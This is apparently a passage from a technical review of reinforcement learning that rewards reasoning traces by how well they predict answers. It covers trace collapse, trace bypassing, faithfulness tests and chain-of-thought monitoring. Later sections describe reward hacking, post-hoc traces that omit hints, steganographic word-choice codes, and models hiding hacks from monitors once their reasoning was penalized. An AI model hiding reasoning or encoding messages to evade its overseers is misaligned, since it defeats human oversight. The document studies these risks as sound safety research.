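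Training compares traces for the same question, so it responds to the correlation between trace length and reward within each question. The trace term estimates the covariance between the reward and the score function, so if short traces tend to receive higher rewards, they become more common, whether or not their shortness causes the better prediction.

On MATH, the correlation within problems was negative for log-probability and slightly positive for probability, which matches the dip appearing only with log-probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that probability compresses differences between small values. This can reverse which trace gets the higher reward. For example, a short trace might leave the correct answer with a probability of 0.05. A long trace might reach the correct answer 40% of the time, giving it a probability of 0.9, and otherwise reach a wrong answer, which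 lowers the correct answer's probability to 0.001.

| Trace | Average probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Long, confident when wrong | 0.36 | −4.19 |
| Long, less confident when wrong (0.02) | 0.37 | −2.39 |

With the probability reward, the long trace scores higher from the beginning. With the log-probability reward, it scores higher only once it succeeds more than 57% of the time or the model becomes less certain after doubtful reasoning. The prediction term directly trains the model to be less certain in those cases. The example could therefore explain both the dip and the recovery, though nobody has tested it against the training runs.

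### Attempts to keep traces long

Kwiatkowski and colleagues first tried a stronger KL penalty on the long-answer datasets. It kept the traces longer, but the log-probability of the answers fell accordingly. When the divergence is summed over tokens, the penalty can also be smaller for a model that stops reasoning than for one that learns to reason differently. If a model always writes one short trace that the original model would have written once in a million tries, the divergence is only 13.8 nats. Changing a 474-token trace by an average of 0.1 nats per token gives a divergence of 47 nats.

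They also penalized short traces directly, with the extra reward

$$R_\ell(z) = c\, \min\big(|z| - \ell_0,\, 0\big),$$

where $|z|$ is the trace's length and $\ell_0$ is a threshold of 100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens. Traces above the threshold lose nothing. To set $c$, they divided the rise in reward over the first 40 steps of an earlier run by the fall in trace length over the same steps. If the reward had risen by 40 nats while traces lost 400 tokens, each missing token would cost 0.1 nats.

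This penalty also preserved length and made the answers less probable, more so at higher thresholds. Part of the early rise in reward must have come from the prediction term rather than from shorter traces, so $c$ was probably larger than necessary. A length penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so the model can avoid it by adding filler.

The warm start, which trained the model on answers with traces in the context before reinforcement learning, addressed a different cause of collapse. Before this training, the correct answer was more probable directly after the question than after a trace. The traces may have lowered its probability because they were unfamiliar to the model, or because they separated the answer from the question. After the warm start, traces still became shorter during reinforcement learning but levelled off at about 100 to 200 tokens, which supports the view that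 unfamiliarity causes much of the collapse. However, perplexity on the proofs stayed close to that of SFT, so the remaining traces helped little.

### Why the traces did not recover on proofs

One proposed explanation is that long traces take longer to learn, because credit is harder to assign over many tokens. Short traces would then do better early and lose that advantage later, as they did on mathematics problems. Kwiatkowski and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the probability reward caused no dip on the same problems, and that a length penalty should have helped by giving long traces time to improve. The second objection is weaker if the runs were too short for any improvement to show.

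They also suggest that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally while it predicts the answer. Teacher forcing makes this more likely, because by the time the model predicts the tenth line of a proof, it has read the first nine correct lines, which may help more than any trace it could write. A trace would then help mainly at the start, where the model has to guess the approach. A short answer such as "33" contains no working to read. Kwiatkowski and colleagues propose testing this with datasets whose answers range from short to long, but they did not do so.

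A feedback loop between the writer and the predictor may then complete the collapse. The prediction term trains the model only on the traces it currently writes. Once most of them are empty, the model gets better at predicting without reasoning, while long traces become less familiar and score even worse. Long traces also become rare. If the model leaves the trace empty 99% of the time, all four traces in a group are empty 96% of the time, and their advantages are then zero. This account fits the partial success of the warm start. It also implies that recovery depends on long traces becoming useful before they disappear, which probably happened on mathematics problems but not on proofs.

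Small groups cannot be the main cause, since traces on short-answer problems also ended at 284 tokens or more with groups of four.

### JEPO's longer training on proofs

Tang and colleagues trained on the same kind of proofs and reached a higher held-out probability with JEPO than with SFT. Their setup differed in several ways besides training about ten times as long:

| Setting | Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
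|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3 billion | 8 and 70 billion |
| Questions per batch | 8 | 128 and 64 |
| Traces per question | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0000004 |
| KL weight on proofs | None | 0.001 |

The learning rate and batch size may matter as much as the duration. In the smaller study, much of the shortening happened within the first 40 steps, or 320 questions. A learning rate 25 times lower and batches at least 8 times larger give the predictor more time to adapt to traces before the writer stops producing them. The KL penalty is too weak to have prevented a collapse by itself, and JEPO's formatting rule allows empty traces.

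JEPO's gain over SFT is probably real. Averaging over four traces tends to underestimate the log-probability of a proof, which puts JEPO at a slight disadvantage because SFT's score is exact. However, Tang and colleagues matched the two methods by passes through the data, and JEPO uses much more computation per pass.

The gain could also come from data augmentation rather than reasoning. JEPO trains the model on each proof after several different traces, and this variety may reduce overfitting. Running SFT for equally long on proofs that follow traces from a frozen model would test this. If it matched JEPO, learning to write better traces would have contributed nothing to the result.

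## Making the prediction depend on the trace

Most of these methods let the predictor read the question as well as the trace, so the target's probability is $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$. The predictor can therefore ignore the trace and work directly from the question, which researchers call a shortcut or bypass. The prediction term can strengthen the bypass, because it raises the target's probability by whatever route is easiest to learn. The traces that shrank to nothing on proofs are an obvious case. The bypass is harder to notice when a model keeps writing long, sensible traces that no longer affect its predictions.

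Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call a reasoning process faithful if the question influences the answer only through the trace:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, z) = p_\theta(y \mid z).$$

### Reading traces to oversee a model

People who oversee models read their traces to look for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a language model reading another model's traces can catch reward hacking in programming tasks far better than one that sees only actions and outputs. The monitor can be weaker than the model it watches. A bypass undermines this oversight, because the trace can show no sign of a problem while something else in the question determines the answer.

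Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measured how often reasoning traces acknowledge hints that change the model's answer. They added a suggested answer to GPQA questions and kept the cases in which it changed the model's answer. Four other models judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

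### Predicting from the trace alone

Markovian training prevents the model from bypassing the trace by removing the question once the trace is written. The same network then predicts the target from the trace alone. In the circle problem, the predictor might receive only "the squared radius is $34 - c$, so $c$ is 33". The frozen model's reference score cancels when training compares traces, so hiding the question is the main difference between this method and a plain log-probability reward.

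Viteri and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compare the trace to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that has to compress its input and then reconstruct it. They limit traces to 50 tokens for SVAMP and ARC-Challenge, 100 for GSM8K, and 150 for MMLU and the sums of fifteen numbers. On Wikipedia, the 50-token trace is too short to hold a copy of the 100-token target. Answers to questions are much shorter, so the limit does not stop the model from writing the answer in the trace. For these tasks, Viteri and colleagues rely on their argument that hard problems need the extra forward passes of a written trace.

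This argument is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers, but less so for an MMLU question that tests recall. The model could also restore the bypass by copying the question into the trace. A short word problem fits in 100 tokens, and a predictor given the copy can answer as directly as before. An overseer would at least see that the trace contained no working.

Similarly, for a Wikipedia article on apoptosis, a form of cell death, the trained model's trace mostly condensed the opening sentences, while the untrained model's trace commented on the formal style. A condensed version helps a predictor that no longer has access to the article, but would help little if the article were still available. Gains on this task therefore partly measure how well the trace replaces the missing text.

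### The cost in accuracy

Viteri and colleagues also trained a control with the same hyperparameters, whose predictor sees the question as well as the trace. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Before training | Markovian | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | −6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | +1.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | −13.2 |
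| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | −1.0 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% | −3.6 |

Only the differences on GSM8K and MMLU are larger than can be explained by the confidence intervals. The GSM8K gap may have little to do with hiding the question, since Markovian training reached 62.2% there without its prediction term. The MMLU gap is easier to attribute to the bottleneck. Recall questions need little working, so the control does well by predicting directly from the question, whereas the Markovian trace must contain everything the predictor needs to choose among the options.

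The large improvements over the untrained model are less informative. Untrained Llama's 21.4% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the improvement probably comes from learning to reach an answer within the token limit. In one sample, the untrained model used all its tokens on general advice about addition without adding the numbers. The results also depend on the model. Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the sums that Llama learned almost perfectly.

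On Wikipedia, the Markovian model gave the target an average log-probability of −2.56, compared with −2.90 for the control. This is odd because the control receives the preceding text in addition to its trace and should predict at least as well. Its training may have gone badly on this task, which makes it a doubtful baseline for the tests that follow.

### Damaging the trace

If a prediction depends on the trace, damaging the trace should make the prediction worse. To test this, Viteri and colleagues had each model write its own traces for held-out examples, then damaged between 20% and 100% of each trace in one of five ways and measured how far the target's log-probability fell. The table shows how much further it fell, in nats, for the Markovian model than for the control when both were tested on Wikipedia. Each entry is based on 1,024 examples.

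| Share damaged | Tokens deleted | Characters replaced | End cut off | Start cut off | Digits replaced | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.459 | 0.457 | 0.254 | −0.009 | 0.016 | 0.235 |
| 40% | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.368 | 0.121 | 0.025 | 0.440 |
| 60% | 1.002 | 1.042 | 0.596 | 0.284 | 0.035 | 0.592 |
| 80% | 1.069 | 1.079 | 1.020 | 0.622 | 0.038 | 0.766 |
| 100% | 1.263 | 1.084 | 1.258 | 1.262 | 0.039 | 0.981 |

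The mean gap grows steadily from 0.235 to 0.981 nats. Replacing digits hardly matters, probably because most of these traces contain few numbers.

The Markovian model lost an average of 8.9 percentage points more accuracy than the control on the question-answering tasks. The gap was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU, so ARC-Challenge accounts for more than half of the total.

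Arithmetic was the exception, with a gap of −1.5 points. Both models began at about 98%, and replacing 20% of the characters made each lose roughly half of its correct answers. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the contradiction between an intact question and garbled working may confuse the control. The control's heavy reliance on its trace seems more important, because nothing forced it to rely on the trace. It presumably couldn't add fifteen numbers without written working, so it couldn't bypass the trace.

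### How much of the gap is built in

On the other tasks, much of the gap follows from the setup. When the whole trace is removed, the control still has the question and the Markovian model has nothing, so the Markovian model would lose more even if both had learned to use traces equally well. Partial damage has the same problem, because the control can use the question to interpret a garbled trace. The tests confirm that the bottleneck works as intended, but they are weak evidence that training changed how the model reasons.

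A fairer test would give both models the same information, for example by hiding the question from the control as well. Another option, which is one of the tests Wang and colleagues use, is to keep the question and swap in a coherent trace that leads to a different answer. If the control then gives that answer despite seeing the original question, it must be relying on the trace. Changing the question and keeping the trace would not be informative for a Markovian model, because its predictor never sees the question.

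Even a fair test of this kind can mislead. Jia and colleagues measured how far a model's predictions moved when they blocked its access to the trace. Qwen3-8B disclosed the hints more often than the other model, but its predictions moved less, so the measure ranked the two models in the wrong order. A gradient-based measure, which compares how sensitive the answer is to prompt tokens and to trace tokens, ranked them correctly.

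### Traces that other models can use

Viteri and colleagues also tested whether other models could use the traces that Llama wrote for GSM8K. As training went on, the traces became more useful to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, roughly in step with Llama's own reward. GPT-2 is a small, old model that could hardly decode a sophisticated private code, so its improvement is good evidence that the traces contain useful information in plain language. Llama could also use traces that Mistral wrote for Wikipedia.

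But that information may be little more than the answer. In a sample GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, 10 times as much as the smallest. In its trace, the trained model divides 120 by 10, subtracts the result from 120, and ends by stating that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. GPT-2 could predict "108" by copying it from the last sentence, without using either calculation. Removing that sentence before giving GPT-2 the trace would show how much the working contributes.

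Transfer to other models also doesn't rule out a code alongside the plain text, because Llama might get extra information from its word choices that other models miss. A larger gain for Llama wouldn't prove that such a code exists, since the prediction term trains Llama on its own traces and the other models never see them in training.

### A sufficient trace can still misreport the reasons

Jia and colleagues distinguish three properties of a trace:

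- It is *sufficient* if it determines the answer.
- It is *complete* if the question adds nothing to the prediction once the trace is known.
- It is *necessary* if changing the trace changes the answer.

Markovian training rewards sufficiency and guarantees completeness. It also favours necessity, because the predictor has no other source of information about the question.

A trace with all three properties can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, because the model sees the question while it writes the trace. Suppose a question contains a hint that the answer is 12. The model can adopt the hint, invent a calculation that ends in 12, and leave the hint out of the trace. The predictor reads the calculation and answers 12. Changing the calculation would change the answer, but an overseer reading the trace would not learn about the hint. Viteri and colleagues therefore claim only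 that the trace is sufficient for predicting the answer.

Evidence suggests that models decide before they write. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on a reasoning model's internal activations to predict whether it would call an external tool. In some cases, the classifier could do this before the model had produced any reasoning tokens. When they altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision, its behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. In its traces, the model often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

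How common this is depends on the question's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) used a classifier to read a model's final answer from its activations long before the trace revealed it, especially on easy MMLU questions. The effect was weaker on GPQA-Diamond, where the traces showed more signs of real reasoning. Stopping the trace once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. This supports the doubts about MMLU above.

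The damage tests give weak evidence of the same behaviour on ARC-Challenge. Cutting off the start of the trace lowered the Markovian model's score by 43.9 points more than the control's, while cutting off the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. On GSM8K, the end mattered more, as expected if the answer comes after the working. The ARC-Challenge pattern would fit traces that name an option first and then explain it, though the control's behaviour also affects these differences.

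*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a test that could settle the question for yes-or-no answers. It averages the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, separately for questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction. If new activations that point along this direction usually precede a "yes", the answer was already present before the trace began. Viteri and colleagues relied on the damage and transfer tests and did not examine the model's internals.

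### Private encodings

A model could also hide the answer in its wording, a practice called steganography. For example, it might begin the trace with "First" when the answer is even and "To start" when it is odd. The prediction term would train the predictor to read such a code, so the reward would rise even if the visible reasoning did not improve.

Markovian training relies partly on its KL penalty to deter such codes. To signal one of 100 possible answers, the model could choose among 100 phrasings that are equally likely under the frozen model. Always picking the phrasing that matches the answer adds $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats of divergence, or 0.46 after multiplying by the penalty weight of 0.1. Standardized advantages are typically about 1, so the penalty discourages such a code but does not rule it out.

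Open reasoning may diverge less from the frozen model than a code would. Once the trace contains "120 / 10 =", the frozen model also assigns "12" a high probability, so a correct next step adds little divergence. Viteri and colleagues think gradient descent also finds natural-language reasoning more easily than a code. This is plausible for a model trained on human text, but they do not test it separately. A direct test would be to have another model paraphrase each trace before it reaches the predictor, which would preserve the meaning but remove most of a code based on word choice.

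### Predictable filler

Rewards based on likelihood can also favour text that is merely easy to predict. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models to answer requests with added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. Programs checked the constraints but not whether the response answered the request. To protect quality, the researchers tried adding a bonus for responses that a frozen copy of the model found likely given the request alone:

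$$r = r_{\text{ver}} + 0.1\, e^{\ell} \quad \text{if } r_{\text{ver}} > 0,$$

where $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of constraints met and $\ell$ is the response's average log-probability per token. Their own method, CALIF, instead gives a fixed bonus when $\ell$ lies between two reference values. It withdraws the whole reward when $\ell$ rises above the upper value, which comes from a response that the original model wrote without the constraints. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with another language model rating quality from 1 to 10.

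| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Log-probability per token | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the likelihood bonus, the model learned to repeat itself, and the share of distinct two-token sequences in its responses fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Quality also fell sharply with the verifier alone, so the bonus did not cause the whole decline. But the bonus did not prevent the decline either, and it replaced very short responses with long, repetitive ones.

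The bonus was small, rising from about 0.02 to 0.05. But when all eight responses to a prompt meet the same constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO's standardization makes the update as large as it would be for a bigger difference.

This experiment scored responses that the model wrote, not traces. Predictive gain scores a fixed target, so the model can't raise its reward by replacing the target with something easier to predict. The KL penalty is a closer parallel, because it favours traces to which the frozen model assigns high probability, and these can include repetitive text. In one arithmetic sample, the Markovian model reached the correct total of 761 and then filled its remaining tokens with empty remarks about addition, which do little harm once the trace contains the answer.

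Filler may improve the prediction when the predictor can see the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers after spans of meaningless text, such as counting or the digits of pi. The log-probability gain stayed positive even when an attention mask hid earlier parts of the prompt from the filler. A reward based on predictive gain would reinforce such filler if it scored higher than the other traces in its group. Markovian training gives filler no such advantage, because a predictor that can't see the question can't learn anything about the product from the digits of pi.

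### Blocking the bypass less completely

Wang and colleagues warn that forcing the trace alone to determine the answer from the start may produce poor traces, including ones that simply reveal the answer. They keep the question in place and use supervised training to make the model rely on its trace. Besides ordinary examples, the training data include three kinds of altered ones:

- The question stays the same, but the trace leads to a different answer, which becomes the target.
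- The question contains a misleading cue, while the trace and the answer stay the same.
- The question is missing, and the model has to answer from the trace.

The model trains only on the answer in the altered examples, so it does not learn to write false traces. An attention mask prevents the answer's tokens from attending directly to the question's tokens when the trained model answers a new question. Across three models and four benchmarks, this raised the overall faithfulness score by an average of 37% over the strongest alternative, with competitive accuracy.

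The mask gave better accuracy and faithfulness than deleting the question, but its guarantee is weaker. The network computes its internal representation of the trace with access to the question, and the answer can draw on that representation. Information that never appears in the words of the trace can therefore reach the answer, whereas Markovian training gives the predictor only those words.

Jia and colleagues apply a similar idea within policy gradient training. One of their methods blocks attention from the answer to the prompt during the update. Another leaves the forward pass unchanged and blocks only the gradient along those connections, so that training cannot directly strengthen the bypass. In both cases, the model writes and scores its responses as usual. These methods made shortcuts more visible in the traces and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints.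 The experiments used a verifier's reward, but masking the gradient would also suit predictive gain, because most of the bypass's training comes from the prediction term.

### Penalizing what a trace contains

A more direct approach is to reward or penalize the content of the trace. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor's judgment to the reward can produce more capable and better-behaved agents under light optimization, but warned that stronger optimization can teach a model to hide its intentions.

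Google observed this effect by accident in a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, when a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to the model's safety.

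In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the silence. But this compares only two runs, and the frequency of certain words is a rough measure of disclosure.

Predictive gain applies no such pressure, because the reward depends on the target's probability and nobody scores the wording of the trace. It doesn't encourage disclosure either. A trace that mentions the hint the model followed and one that contains a made-up calculation earn the same reward if they make the answer equally probable.
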